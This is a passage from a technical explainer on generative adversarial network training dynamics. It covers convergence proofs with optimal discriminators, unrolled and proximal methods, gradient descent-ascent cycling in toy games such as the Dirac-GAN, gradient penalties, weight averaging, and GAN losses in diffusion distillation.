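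Gradient training can also get stuck with a single network, when no small change improves it but a very different network would do better. A player using a mixture can still improve gradually in this case, by giving the better network a little more probability. If neither player can improve by a small change in probabilities, their mixtures therefore form a true equilibrium.

The player still has to find that better network, and exact best responses can't be computed for realistic networks. The method can therefore guarantee only the weaker result that neither player can find an improvement with the computing power available to it. In experiments, its mixtures showed less mode collapse than ordinary GANs and were harder for a new opponent to exploit. But every network with a positive weight has to stay in memory, and *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* describes finding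 near-equilibria that use only a few networks as one of the field's most important challenges.

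## Keeping the discriminator optimal while the generator moves slowly

The original GAN paper contains a convergence proof for the same unrestricted game in which, as the example of zeros and ones showed, best responses can cycle forever. The two results don't conflict, because Goodfellow and colleagues analysed a different procedure. Their discriminator moves to its exact optimum in every round, but their generator takes only a small step that lowers

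M(θ) = max over φ of V(θ, φ)

M is the payoff after the discriminator's best response, so the minimax solution is the generator with the lowest M. A generator that best-responds to a frozen discriminator lowers V but may raise M, as happened in the game of zeros and ones when the generator jumped from 10% ones to 100%.

### The convexity argument

The proof treats M as a function of the generator's distribution instead of its parameters. In the game of zeros and ones, M is the bowl described earlier, and each fixed discriminator gives one of the straight lines beneath it. At each point, M is the highest of these lines (or flat surfaces, if there are more than two outcomes). A curve formed this way is always convex, so every local minimum of M is also global. If the discriminator is unrestricted, the only minimum is at the data distribution.

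The line for the optimal discriminator touches M at the generator's current position, so it has the same slope as M there. The 2020 paper *Smoothness and Stability in GANs* makes this step more rigorous by showing that, for a loss that is convex in the generator's distribution, the optimal discriminator is the derivative of the loss. The generator can therefore find the slope of M with the discriminator frozen, provided the generator moves only a little before the discriminator readjusts.

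At 10% ones, the slope is −0.65. If the generator moves by a tenth of the slope each time, its share of ones rises from 10% to 16%, then 19%, then 21%, approaching the correct 25%. If it moves by more than about three quarters of the slope, it can't settle at 25%, because each step overshoots by more than the error it corrects.

The argument also works on the circle if the generator can move probability directly from one place to another. Suppose the generator starts with all its probability at 0. In each round, the discriminator puts its bump in the best place, and the generator moves 10% of its probability there, taken proportionally from its current distribution. M falls from 0.33 to 0.02 in ten rounds and then stays between about 0.02 and 0.05. If the generator moved 100% instead, it would be playing a best response, and the players would cycle again.

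The proof needs an unlimited generator that can adjust the probability of every sample, an unlimited discriminator that reaches its optimum in every round, and small enough steps. In the MIT lecture notes *Are GANs Truly Distributive Learners?*, Mądry, Aiylam and colleagues (2018) point out that unlimited networks and a fully optimised discriminator are rare in applications. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that a real generator changes its parameters rather than each sample's probability directly, and that using a neural network introduces many critical points. They rely on such networks performing well in practice.

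"Generative Adversarial Nets" used one discriminator step for each generator step in its experiments. The paper expects the discriminator to stay near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly. It also warns that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator could make the generator map too many random inputs to the same sample. A full best response by the generator is the extreme case, because the generator is trained to its optimum against a fixed discriminator.

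### The shape of M on the circle

M looks very different when the generator moves points, as the circle generator does. In the one-point game, M is about 1/3 at every angle and only about 10⁻¹⁹ lower at the data points. Its slope is never more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ per radian, so a generator whose steps equal the slope would need over 10¹⁷ steps to move one radian.

In the three-point game, M is 0 when the generator matches the data, but it stays near 1/3 as long as some data point has no generated point nearby. The table shows what happens as one generated point approaches the remaining data point while the other two are already in the right place.

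| Distance still to go | M | Slope of M per radian |
|---|---|---|
| 120° (on another data point) | 0.333 | about 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 60° | 0.333 | 0.0001 |
| 45° | 0.333 | 0.01 |
| 30° | 0.315 | 0.18 |
| 15° | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 6° | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 0° | 0 | (corner) |

A point that starts 60° away would eventually get there, but one that starts on top of another generated point would in practice never leave. If all three points start at 0, as in Theorem C.2, small steps stop the cycle but leave the generator collapsed at 0.

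The convexity argument doesn't help here because moving points is different from moving probability. Moving probability from 0 to 2π/3 means producing fewer samples at 0 and more at 2π/3, with none in between. A point has to travel through the space between them, where the discriminator's score is almost zero and almost flat.

Goodfellow and colleagues knew that gradients could be weak early in training, when the discriminator rejects generated samples with high confidence and log(1 − D) hardly changes with the generator. They suggested training the generator to maximise log D instead. On the circle, the logarithm of a single bump is −10 times the squared distance, so at 120° the new objective raises the slope from 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to about 42. But it doesn't change the direction in which each point moves. Three points that start together receive the same gradient and stay together, so the generator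 remains collapsed.

### Learning two Gaussians

With smoother data, training can converge if the generator takes small steps, even though it moves its samples. Li, Madry and colleagues (2018) proved this for a small GAN in *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*. The data are an equal mixture of two Gaussians on a line, each with standard deviation 1. The generator produces a mixture of the same kind and can change only the two means.

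The discriminator chooses two intervals and scores samples 1 inside them and 0 outside. Two intervals are enough for an optimal discriminator because the densities of two such mixtures cross at most three times. The payoff uses f(t) = t, so M is 1 plus the total variation distance between the data and generator distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set.

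In their theorem, the true means are at least δ apart and no further than C from zero, and the generator's starting means meet the same conditions. If the discriminator is optimal at every step and the generator takes small enough gradient steps, the total variation distance falls to δ or less. For a fixed C, the number of steps is polynomial in 1/δ. (The proof adds a tiny amount of noise to avoid a few exceptional positions.)

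M isn't convex in the two means, so the proof can't use the 2014 argument. Li and colleagues show that the slope of M has a positive lower bound until the generator is close to the data, and that it changes by at most half during one small step. Each step therefore lowers the distance by at least a fixed amount. They also show that the two generated means can't merge or diverge to infinity, so the descent continues until the distance is small.

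The lower bound on the slope shrinks rapidly as C grows, roughly as a power of e^(−C²), so a generator that starts far from the data faces much the same problem as on the circle. The discriminator may also fail to converge. In one run, the generator stayed close to its solution after reaching the data, but the optimal intervals varied wildly because M has a corner there.

Li and colleagues then compared three ways of training, with true means at −0.5 and 0.5. They started the generator from a grid of positions between −1 and 1 and trained 120 times from each position, with random starting intervals for the discriminator. A run succeeded if the total variation distance was below 0.1 after 3,000 iterations.

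Training with the optimal discriminator always succeeded unless the generator's two means started in the same place, because nothing could then separate them. Ordinary gradient training of both players often failed. Unrolled training with five steps, which the next part explains, did better but still often failed.

One cause is what they call discriminator collapse. An interval that lies entirely where generated samples are more common than real ones lowers the discriminator's payoff, so gradient steps shrink it to zero width. It then can't grow again and gives the generator no gradient. In one example, the true means are −2 and 2, the generated means are −1 and 2.5, and one interval runs from −1 to 0.2. Many discriminator steps against this fixed generator remove the interval instead of moving it somewhere useful. So extra discriminator training doesn't always produce the optimal discriminator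 that the theorem assumes.

### Letting the generator anticipate the reply

The unrolled GAN of Metz and colleagues tries to approximate M without finding the optimal discriminator. Before each generator update, it simulates K gradient steps of the discriminator. If φ_K(θ, φ) is the discriminator after those steps, the generator lowers

V_K(θ, φ) = V(θ, φ_K(θ, φ))

The real discriminator then takes an ordinary step, starting from the parameters it had before the simulation. With K = 0, this is standard GAN training. As K grows, V_K approaches M, provided the simulated steps reach the best discriminator rather than a local optimum.

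The gradient of V_K has two parts. The first is the effect of changing the generator while holding φ_K fixed. The second is the effect of that change on the payoff through φ_K. If the generator starts to concentrate on one point, the simulated discriminator lowers its score there, and the second part discourages the move. Giving the real discriminator K steps per generator step would provide only the first part.

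The second part disappears once the discriminator reaches an optimum, because small changes in φ then have no first-order effect on V. The 2014 proof can use a frozen discriminator for small steps for the same reason. Anticipation therefore matters most when the discriminator is partly trained.

Metz and colleagues tested the method on the ring of eight clusters where the ordinary GAN had rotated from cluster to cluster. The clusters were Gaussians with standard deviation 0.02, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 2. With ten unrolling steps, the generator quickly spread over all eight and converged to the data distribution.

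They also tested the two parts of the gradient separately. When the discriminator kept up with the generator, training became stable at three unrolling steps with or without the second part. They then slowed the discriminator by updating the generator five times for each discriminator update. Stable training then took five unrolling steps with both parts and ten with only the first. This is fairly direct evidence that anticipating the discriminator's response helps when the discriminator lags behind.

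On the same ring, Metz and colleagues trained the generator against an ensemble of recent discriminators and saw no visible gain in stability. Spacing the stored discriminators further apart made training less stable. Fictitious GAN did better on such a ring, but it also trains the discriminator against past generators.

On coloured digits, for all three network sizes, one step of unrolling increased the divergence between the real and generated colours relative to an ordinary GAN, while five steps reduced it. Metz and colleagues suspect that oscillation caused the increase. Computation per update grows in proportion to the number of steps. On the circle, even unlimited unrolling would help little if the generator starts out collapsed, since M itself is almost flat there.

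*Revisiting GANs by Best-Response Constraint* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) estimates the second part of the gradient using only first derivatives, to reduce the computation needed to include the discriminator's reply. If both players use exactly the same payoff, however, this estimate equals minus the first part, so the generator's total gradient is zero. The approximation can therefore be useful only when the two players' objectives differ, which means the game is no longer zero-sum.

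### Solutions when the generator moves first

A Nash equilibrium may be the wrong goal if the generator anticipates the discriminator's reply. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that a GAN is a sequential game in which the generator moves first and the discriminator replies. They call a generator and discriminator pair a global minimax point if the generator minimises M and the discriminator is a best reply to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium.

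A global minimax point exists whenever the payoff is continuous and the sets of choices are closed and bounded. The one-point circle game therefore has such a point, with the generator on one data point and the bump on another, even though it has no pure equilibrium. But finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* notes that M requires a global maximum over discriminators, whereas practical algorithms usually look for local ones. That 2023 paper is one of a series of attempts to define a suitable local solution.

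Jin and colleagues propose the local minimax point. At such a pair (θ⋆, φ⋆), the discriminator can't gain by a small change. The generator can't gain by a small change either, if the discriminator may then readjust within a small distance of φ⋆. Every local Nash equilibrium meets this definition, but the converse fails. Their example is the payoff

V(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y²

where x minimises and y maximises. At (0, 0), x could gain by moving if y stayed put, since V would become −x². But y can reply with 2.5x, which raises V to 5.25x². The point is therefore a local minimax point and not a Nash equilibrium.

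Local minimax points don't always exist, and a global minimax point need not be a local one. For example, when the three-point generator matches the data, every discriminator is a best reply, so pairing the generator with any discriminator gives a global minimax point. If all three of the discriminator's bumps are 15° to one side of a data point, the generator could lower V by moving slightly towards them. A smooth payoff has zero slope at a local minimax point, so this pair isn't one.

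Jin and colleagues also prove a version of the 2014 convergence result that doesn't need convexity. If the payoff is smooth and the discriminator is always nearly optimal, small generator steps lead to a point where a smoothed version of M is nearly flat. This guarantee is weak on the circle, where M is nearly flat almost everywhere.

The proximal equilibrium of Farnia and Ozdaglar lets the discriminator readjust at a cost. They replace V with

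V_λ(θ, D) = max over D′ of [V(θ, D′) − (λ/2) ‖D′ − D‖²]

and call a Nash equilibrium of this new game a λ-proximal equilibrium. The norm measures how different the two discriminators are. With λ = 0, readjusting is free and the solutions are the global minimax points. As λ goes to infinity, readjusting becomes impossible and the solutions become Nash equilibria. Raising λ can only remove solutions. In the quadratic example, (0, 0) is a proximal equilibrium for every λ up to 10.5.

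According to the published version of the paper, *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?* (2020), a larger λ makes the discriminator's inner problem easier to solve, but too large a value may leave the game without an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that, under certain conditions on the optimal discriminators, Wasserstein GANs have a proximal equilibrium with λ above zero at the generator closest to the data. They measure the difference between two discriminators by how much their slopes differ, on average, over the data.

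The one-point circle game has no such equilibrium if the penalty depends on the squared angle that the bump moves. Suppose the generator is at 0 and the bump is at 2π/3. If the generator moves under the bump, the discriminator has to move the bump to escape, which incurs a penalty. M is the same at both data points, so any positive penalty leaves the discriminator with less than before, and the generator gains by moving.

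Farnia and Ozdaglar also used V_λ for training. In each round, the discriminator takes 20 gradient steps with the penalty, and the generator then takes one. On CIFAR-10, they compared this with ordinary training for two types of GAN, each with two network sizes.

| GAN and network size | Ordinary Inception Score | Proximal Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, weight clipping, 64 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
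| Wasserstein, weight clipping, 128 | 2.52 | 4.23 |
| Spectral normalisation, 64 | 5.12 | 5.72 |
| Spectral normalisation, 128 | 5.62 | 6.12 |

All four scores improved by more than their stated margins of 0.12 to 0.25. But ordinary training used only five discriminator steps per generator step, so the extra discriminator training may account for some of the gain. A fairer control would use 20 discriminator steps per generator step without the penalty.

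*On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* uses the same idea to monitor training, adapting the duality gap to games that may have no Nash equilibrium.

### Whether an optimal discriminator is a good teacher

In *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019) reject the idea that GANs succeed by approximately minimising M. With a finite set of training images, an unrestricted discriminator can give those exact images high scores and everything else low scores. For almost any generator with continuous output, M in the original GAN is then 0, its highest possible value, whether the samples look good or bad. The unrestricted discriminator that the 2014 proof requires can therefore make M useless for guiding how the generator moves its samples.

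Wasserstein GANs restrict the discriminator by requiring it to give similar images similar scores, but they usually measure similarity by differences between pixels. A warp that a person would hardly notice can change many pixels. Schäfer and colleagues argue that no known formula measures visual similarity well enough to explain the quality of GAN images.

They tested their view on MNIST by first training a GAN until it produced good digits. When they then froze the generator and trained only the discriminator, its loss quickly fell almost to zero. When they instead kept training both players, the loss stayed fairly stable for a while. The good generator therefore wasn't paired with an optimal discriminator. The overtrained discriminator was also easy to exploit, since its loss rose rapidly after a few generator updates.

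Schäfer and colleagues' explanation depends on how quickly the discriminator can improve. They trained new discriminators against frozen CIFAR-10 generators of different quality. All the discriminators eventually became almost perfect, but they improved more slowly against generators with higher Inception Scores. Joint training might therefore favour good generators because the discriminator takes longer to find their faults. The link between learning speed and visual quality is their hypothesis, and this experiment shows only a correlation.

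The payoff x² + 10xy + y² illustrates how joint training can settle away from any minimax solution. For any fixed x, the maximising player can raise the payoff without limit, so M is infinite everywhere. Yet simultaneous gradient steps converge to (0, 0) when the step sizes are 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y, although they diverge when both step sizes are 0.03.

Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because its players know the data distribution exactly and its generator can match it. The generator's smooth densities always overlap with the data's, so a discriminator can't separate them perfectly. Schäfer and colleagues are concerned with finite sets of images, where a discriminator can perfectly separate real images from generated ones.

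Both sides find that anticipation helps. Schäfer and colleagues trained GANs with competitive gradient descent, in which each player's step accounts for the other's simultaneous step. Among the combinations they tried on CIFAR-10, this method with the Wasserstein loss and no explicit limit on the discriminator gave the highest Inception Score. It needed considerably more computation than a Wasserstein GAN with spectral normalisation and an ordinary optimiser.

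## What gradient steps do instead

In practical GAN training, each network takes a small gradient step, the generator to decrease V and the discriminator to increase it. This procedure is called gradient descent-ascent. The steps are simultaneous if both players use the old parameters, and alternating if one player moves first and the other uses the first player's updated parameters. On the circle, small steps usually end the cycle, but where the generator ends up depends on how many points it has and how fast the discriminator learns.

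### The one-point game collapses instead of cycling

Suppose the generated point and the bump are both near the data point at 0. The other data points are then too far away to matter, so

V(θ, φ) ≈ ⅓ exp(−10φ²) − exp(−10(θ − φ)²)

For small angles, very small steps move the players at speeds

dθ/dt = −20θ + 20φ

dφ/dt = −20θ + (40/3)φ

The eigenvalues of this system are about −3.3 ± 11.1i. The players approach θ = φ = 0 because the real part is negative, and they circle it on the way in because the imaginary part is nonzero. Finite steps add some outward motion. A simultaneous step of size h multiplies the distance by |1 + hλ|, where λ is the eigenvalue, so the distance shrinks only if h is less than 0.05. Alternating steps converge for h up to about 0.068. With simultaneous steps of 0.02, each turn takes about 27 steps and reduces the distance by roughly two thirds.

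The generated point and the bump both end up on one data point. This is the generator's best response, but it is the worst position for the discriminator, since V is −2/3 and moving the bump in either direction would raise it. The discriminator's gradient is zero there, so the bump doesn't move. If the bump is nudged away, the generated point follows, and the pull of the data point brings both back.

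The same happens from almost any starting position if both players learn equally fast and take very small steps. Write R(φ) for the average real score and S(u) for the generated score, which depends only on the gap u = θ − φ, so that V = R − S. The generator moves at speed S′ and the discriminator at speed R′ + S′, so the gap changes at the rate −R′. The sum R + S therefore changes at the rate

R′(R′ + S′) − S′R′ = (R′)²

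which is never negative. In a cycle the sum would have to return to its starting value, which is impossible unless the bump stands still. Apart from a few exceptional starting positions, the players end where the sum is largest, together on a data point.

The two players may chase each other before they settle. Between data points R′ is almost zero, so the gap hardly changes and both players move round the circle at the same speed, with the generated point behind the bump. For example, if the bump starts at 60° and the generated point at 50°, they pass the data point at 120° and settle at 240°. Becker and colleagues found similar behaviour in their model with bump-shaped functions, where a generated point can move away from all the data at constant speed, driven only by the discriminator's response to its earlier positions.

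Their discriminator can also lower its score at any point, whereas the circle game's discriminator can only slide a bump of fixed height. This makes collapse less stable. A lone generated point with more probability than the data point beneath it stays there only if a penalty on the discriminator's parameters is strong enough. With the circle game's bump width and probabilities, and equal learning rates, their condition requires a penalty strength above about 3.7.

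### A faster discriminator brings the cycle back in slow motion

The collapsed state becomes unstable if the discriminator learns more than 1.5 times as fast as the generator. The bump's tendency to move away from the generated point then outweighs the generator's tendency to catch up.

Suppose the discriminator learns twice as fast and the bump starts slightly off the data point at 0, with the generated point just behind it. The bump moves away and settles on the next data point, leaving the generated point about 83° behind. The generator's slope is now so small that closing the gap with a step size of 0.02 would take tens of millions of iterations. When the generated point arrives, the bump moves on again. The best-response cycle continues, but so slowly that training would appear to have stopped. In single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, it would actually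 stop, because each step would be too small to change θ.

The wait depends heavily on the distance. The figures in the table are for a bump that sits on a data point and a generator that takes steps of 0.04.

| Distance from the bump | Generator's slope | Steps to reach the bump |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.03 | about 60 |
| 60° | 0.0004 | about 3,700 |
| 90° | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 1.4 billion |
| 120° | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |

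A best response covers the 120° in one jump, so the cycle in the original example depends on the players being able to find an optimum that their gradients give them little information about.

### Small steps can find the three-point equilibrium

In the three-point game, small gradient steps can do better than best responses. Near the equilibrium with one generated point and one bump on each data point, each point-bump pair moves independently of the others. The eigenvalues for each pair are about −1.1 ± 1.9i, so simultaneous steps with a step size below 0.45 converge from nearby. The equilibrium also stays stable when the discriminator learns faster than the generator, as long as the steps are small enough.

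Earlier, best responses wrecked a generator that had two points in place and the third 0.1 radians off. Small gradient steps repair that generator if the bumps start on the data points. But a generator whose three points start together stays collapsed, as it did against an optimal discriminator.

### An equilibrium that gradient steps circle

The payoff V = xy shows the opposite failure. Player x minimises V, player y maximises it, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). If x and y must stay between −1 and 1, this is matching pennies, with x and y setting the players' probabilities.

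With very small steps, the players follow dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. They circle the equilibrium at a constant distance because neither player's payoff has any curvature in its own variable to draw them inwards. A simultaneous step of size h takes (x, y) to (x − hy, y + hx), which multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²). For h = 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but by 37% over a full turn of about 63 steps. Halving the step size reduces the growth to about 17% per turn, but no positive step size eliminates it.

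If x moves first and y responds to the new x, the quantity x² + y² − hxy stays the same after every round. For h below 2, this keeps the players on an ellipse, so they neither diverge nor converge.

The extragradient method does converge. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient at the trial position, then goes back and takes the real step with that gradient. With step size h, this multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 − h² + h⁴), which is below 1 for any h between 0 and 1. The trial step lets each player account for where the other is heading, much as unrolling does for the generator.

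### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a GAN that behaves like V = xy. All the real data are at 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin with slope φ. They call it the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. The payoff is

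V(θ, φ) = f(φθ) + f(0)

where f(t) = t gives the Wasserstein payoff and f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) the original logarithmic one. The game is realisable, and its only equilibrium is θ = φ = 0.

When the generated point is to one side of the data, the discriminator tilts its line to separate them, and the tilt pushes the generator towards 0. The tilt keeps growing until the generator reaches 0, so the line is steepest when it would need to be flat for the generator to stop there. The generator overshoots, the discriminator reverses its slope, and the process repeats on the other side. Even if the generator starts at 0, the discriminator's gradient does not flatten a tilted line.

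Mescheder and colleagues prove that, with infinitely small steps, θ² + φ² never changes. With simultaneous steps, the players always move outwards, whatever the learning rate. With alternating steps, the players circled the equilibrium in the paper's runs and showed no sign of converging. Training the discriminator at a faster rate didn't help either. With the alternative objective, in which the generator maximises log D, training converged in continuous time, but extremely slowly.

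In the circle game, the generator can stop at the peak of a bump. A straight line has no peak, so the Dirac generator can stop only when the line is flat.

### Which penalties make it converge

A penalty on the discriminator's slope removes the problem. If the discriminator loses (γ/2)φ², the eigenvalues at the equilibrium become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

The eigenvalues have negative real parts for any γ above zero, so small enough gradient steps converge when started near the equilibrium. The rotation also disappears when γ reaches 2|f′(0)|, which is 2 for the Wasserstein payoff and 1 for the logarithmic one.

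For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues propose two penalties on the square of the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input. R1 averages this quantity over real samples, and R2 averages it over generated samples. Huang and colleagues later combined the two. In the Dirac-GAN, both penalties reduce to (γ/2)φ².

Adding Gaussian noise to real and generated samples also damps the cycling for the logarithmic payoff. The damping is proportional to f″(0), which is zero for the Wasserstein payoff, so noise alone has no damping effect there.

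Penalties that favour a non-zero slope fail to converge. WGAN-GP, a widely used Wasserstein GAN, penalises slopes whose size differs from 1, so it discourages the zero slope required at equilibrium. A Wasserstein GAN that only caps the slope also fails to converge with a fixed number of discriminator updates, because the optimal slope jumps from one extreme to the other as the generator passes 0. The table shows which methods converge when training starts close enough to the equilibrium.

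| Method | Data spread smoothly through the whole space | Data on a thinner set, such as a curve or surface |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | yes | no |
| Wasserstein GAN | no | no |
| WGAN-GP | no | no |
| Noise on the samples | yes | yes |
| R1 or R2 penalty | yes | yes |

The last column is probably closer to practice, because photographs make up only a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations. The discriminator can therefore keep a slope that points away from the data without changing its score on any real image. When the generator drifts in that direction, the slope pushes it farther from the data.

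The theorem for R1 and R2 guarantees convergence only when training starts near the equilibrium. It assumes a realisable game, an equilibrium discriminator that is flat around the data, and a payoff with f″(0) below zero, though a separate proof covers the Wasserstein case. In an experiment on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a 55-layer GAN quickly collapsed without a penalty but trained stably with R1.

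Neither penalty would help the one-point circle game, which isn't realisable. At the collapsed state the bump is centred on both the real and the generated point, so its slope is zero at both and both penalties are zero. Damping removes rotation around a resting point even if that point is a bad one, and R1 holds the bump more firmly at the collapsed state. With γ above 0.1, that state becomes stable however fast the discriminator learns.

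### Rotation in trained networks

*Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reproduced all three behaviours of V = xy with a small GAN trained on CIFAR-10. The generator adds a learned shift to random noise, and the discriminator is a single logistic unit applied to the pixels. Both started near a point where the gradients almost vanish and were trained with a step size of 0.2 and batches of ten samples. Simultaneous steps spiralled outwards, alternating steps settled into a stable cycle, and the extragradient method converged.

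They then added a penalty on the size of both players' parameters. As the penalty increased, simultaneous training went from diverging to following a stable cycle. The cycle then shrank, becoming a single point at a penalty strength between 0.4 and 0.6. This change from a cycle to a point is called a Hopf bifurcation. The generator can only shift noise, so the experiment is evidence about training dynamics and not about image quality.

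Berard and colleagues looked for rotation in realistic networks. They drew a straight line from the parameters at the start of training to the best ones found, and measured the angle between this line and the direction in which both players' gradients would move them. The cosine of this angle changes sign as the line passes through a point that only attracts, and has a bump near a point that the players circle. They also computed the leading eigenvalues at the end of the line, whose imaginary parts are large when rotation is strong.

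They found rotation with both the original loss (in its log D form) and WGAN-GP, on a mixture of two Gaussians, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most of the points where training ended were still stable. The clearest exception was WGAN-GP on the Gaussian mixture, where the motion was almost pure rotation and some eigenvalues indicated instability, yet the generator had learned the data well.

The evidence that the generator was at a saddle point of its loss also came from eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10 with the original loss, the discriminator was at a saddle point too.

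Berard and colleagues compare a stable point of this kind to a ball on a rotating saddle. Gravity pulls the ball off a stationary saddle, but if the saddle turns quickly enough, the downhill direction becomes uphill before the ball gets far. In a GAN, the discriminator's response to the generator corresponds to the saddle's rotation.

The collapsed state in the circle game is stable for a similar reason, although there the discriminator could gain by moving. We therefore can't judge how good a trained GAN is by its stability under gradient steps. The trained networks produced excellent samples at a point that wasn't an equilibrium, whereas the circle generator misses two thirds of the data.

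### Averaging the generator's weights

If the players circle a good solution, an average of the generator's parameters over training should be closer to it than the latest parameters are. *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues, 2018) compares two kinds of average. A uniform average gives every past generator the same weight. An exponential moving average multiplies the old average by β at each step and adds 1 − β times the current parameters, so a generator's weight shrinks as it gets older.

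On V = xy with infinitely small steps, the uniform average converges to the equilibrium, with an error proportional to 1/t after time t. The exponential average keeps circling, but with β = 0.999 per unit of time, its orbit is about a thousandth of the original size. Neither average converges with simultaneous steps, because their spiral grows exponentially.

With real networks, the exponential average generally did better than the uniform one. A uniform average never discards the poor early generators, so Yazıcı and colleagues started it only late in training. In a test on 16 clusters, the exponential average also improved GANs trained with gradient penalties or an extragradient-style optimiser, which suggests that those methods reduced the cycling without removing it.

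Averaging generators' parameters helps when the generators are close together. The circle generators are at different data points, so averaging their angles isn't useful.

An exponential average of the generator's weights is now standard in leading GANs, and diffusion models average their weights this way too. The average normally doesn't affect training, but Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026) use it as a teacher in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*. The current generator and the averaged one receive the same random input, and training penalizes the current generator if their images differ.

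In the Dirac-GAN, this penalty is (α/2)(θ − θ̄)², where θ̄ is the running average of θ. A generator that circles the equilibrium is always some distance from its average, so the penalty slows it down. Nowinowski and Krawiec prove that, in continuous time, any α above zero turns the endless orbit into a spiral that converges to the equilibrium.

They tested the method on photographs of faces using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a trained image classifier extracts from real and generated images. Lower scores are better. Self-distillation reduced the FID of ProjectedGAN, an established design, from 3.90 to 3.15, and the self-distilled version matched the original's best score after about a third of the training. For StyleNAT, a GAN based on transformers, the FID rose slightly, from 2.17 to 2.27.

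Self-distillation can stop a generator from cycling, but it doesn't push a collapsed generator to spread out. A generator that has settled in a collapsed state is identical to its own average, so the penalty is zero.

### What the newer convergence theorems assume

GANs resemble V = xy because the payoff is linear in the generator's distribution. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies games in which each player adjusts parameters, a smooth function turns those parameters into a strategy, and the payoff is linear in each player's strategy. If each player has two strategies and the game has a mixed equilibrium, players taking infinitely small gradient steps typically move in closed loops. With more strategies, the path may never repeat exactly, but the players can keep returning arbitrarily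 close to where they started.

Finite simultaneous steps move the players away from the equilibrium, as in V = xy. The players can also stop where a smooth function is flat, even if the strategies there do not solve the game. Flokas and colleagues show that averaging over time recovers the equilibrium in some cases.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis reach the opposite conclusion for wide two-layer networks, mainly because they assume that the payoff curves in each network's outputs. The effect of this assumption is easy to see if we add curvature to V = xy:

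V = (μ/2)x² + xy − (μ/2)y²

The eigenvalues change from ±i to −μ ± i, so the players spiral inwards for any μ above zero. Even simultaneous steps now converge if h is below 2μ/(1 + μ²), which is about 0.2 for μ = 0.1.

For networks, curvature in the outputs isn't enough. If the outputs stop responding to some changes in the parameters, the gradients can vanish at a point that isn't an equilibrium, as they do in the games of Flokas and colleagues. A very wide network with suitable random starting weights avoids this at first. The main technical part of the proof bounds how far alternating gradient steps can move the parameters, to show that they stay in the region where the outputs respond well. The number of steps needed then grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

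The required width is of order μ²n³/d, where n is the number of training samples and d is the number of inputs. With μ = 1, this is about 275 billion hidden units for MNIST's 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions.

*Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (Bond and Doğan, 2026) exactly describes how a simpler GAN trains. The real data are a few hidden features plus noise in a very high-dimensional space. The generator is linear, and the discriminator scores a sample by its squared length along certain directions. As the dimension grows, the random path of training approaches a deterministic one that can be calculated from a small set of equations.

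In this model, the strength of a feature in the real data determines whether the generator starts to learn it. Whether the generator learns it fully also depends on the strength built into its random inputs. If that strength is lower than the true strength, perfect recovery can become unstable, and training can settle on a generator that is only partly aligned with the data. Bond and Doğan treat such results only as hypotheses about deeper networks.

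### R3GAN and the limits of local convergence

In their 2025 work on the R3GAN system, Huang and colleagues prove that the pairing loss doesn't always converge without a penalty, and that adding either R1 or R2 makes it converge from near the equilibrium. This local guarantee wasn't enough in their digit experiment, where R1 alone failed and varying its strength from 0.1 to 100 didn't help.

They explain that training starts far from the equilibrium. Early on, real and generated samples are far apart, so R1 keeps the discriminator smooth around the real samples, but it can still become extremely steep around the generated ones. The gradients on generated samples did explode in the failed runs, and R2 controls these gradients directly.

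Because the loss was stable, Huang and colleagues could also drop many of the tricks in StyleGAN2, an influential 2020 image GAN, and use a more modern network. When they compared networks of similar size on face images, the FID changed as follows.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
| The same, with the new loss | 11.65 |
| The same, with modernised networks | 7.05 |

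After the simplification, most of the improvement came from changes to the networks. With full training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

### GAN losses in current image and video models

Diffusion models have replaced GANs as the main method for generating images (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*). A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it gradually, which can take dozens or hundreds of passes through a large network, while a GAN needs only one. Developers therefore use GAN losses to turn a slow diffusion model into a fast one, a process called adversarial distillation. The fast model starts with the slow model's weights, and a discriminator compares the fast model's images with real ones or with the slow model's.

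One widely available example is FLUX Schnell, which generates images in a few steps. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), its developers say they trained it by adversarial distillation but haven't disclosed the full recipe. For video, *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several methods that use adversarial training to reduce generation to one or a few steps.

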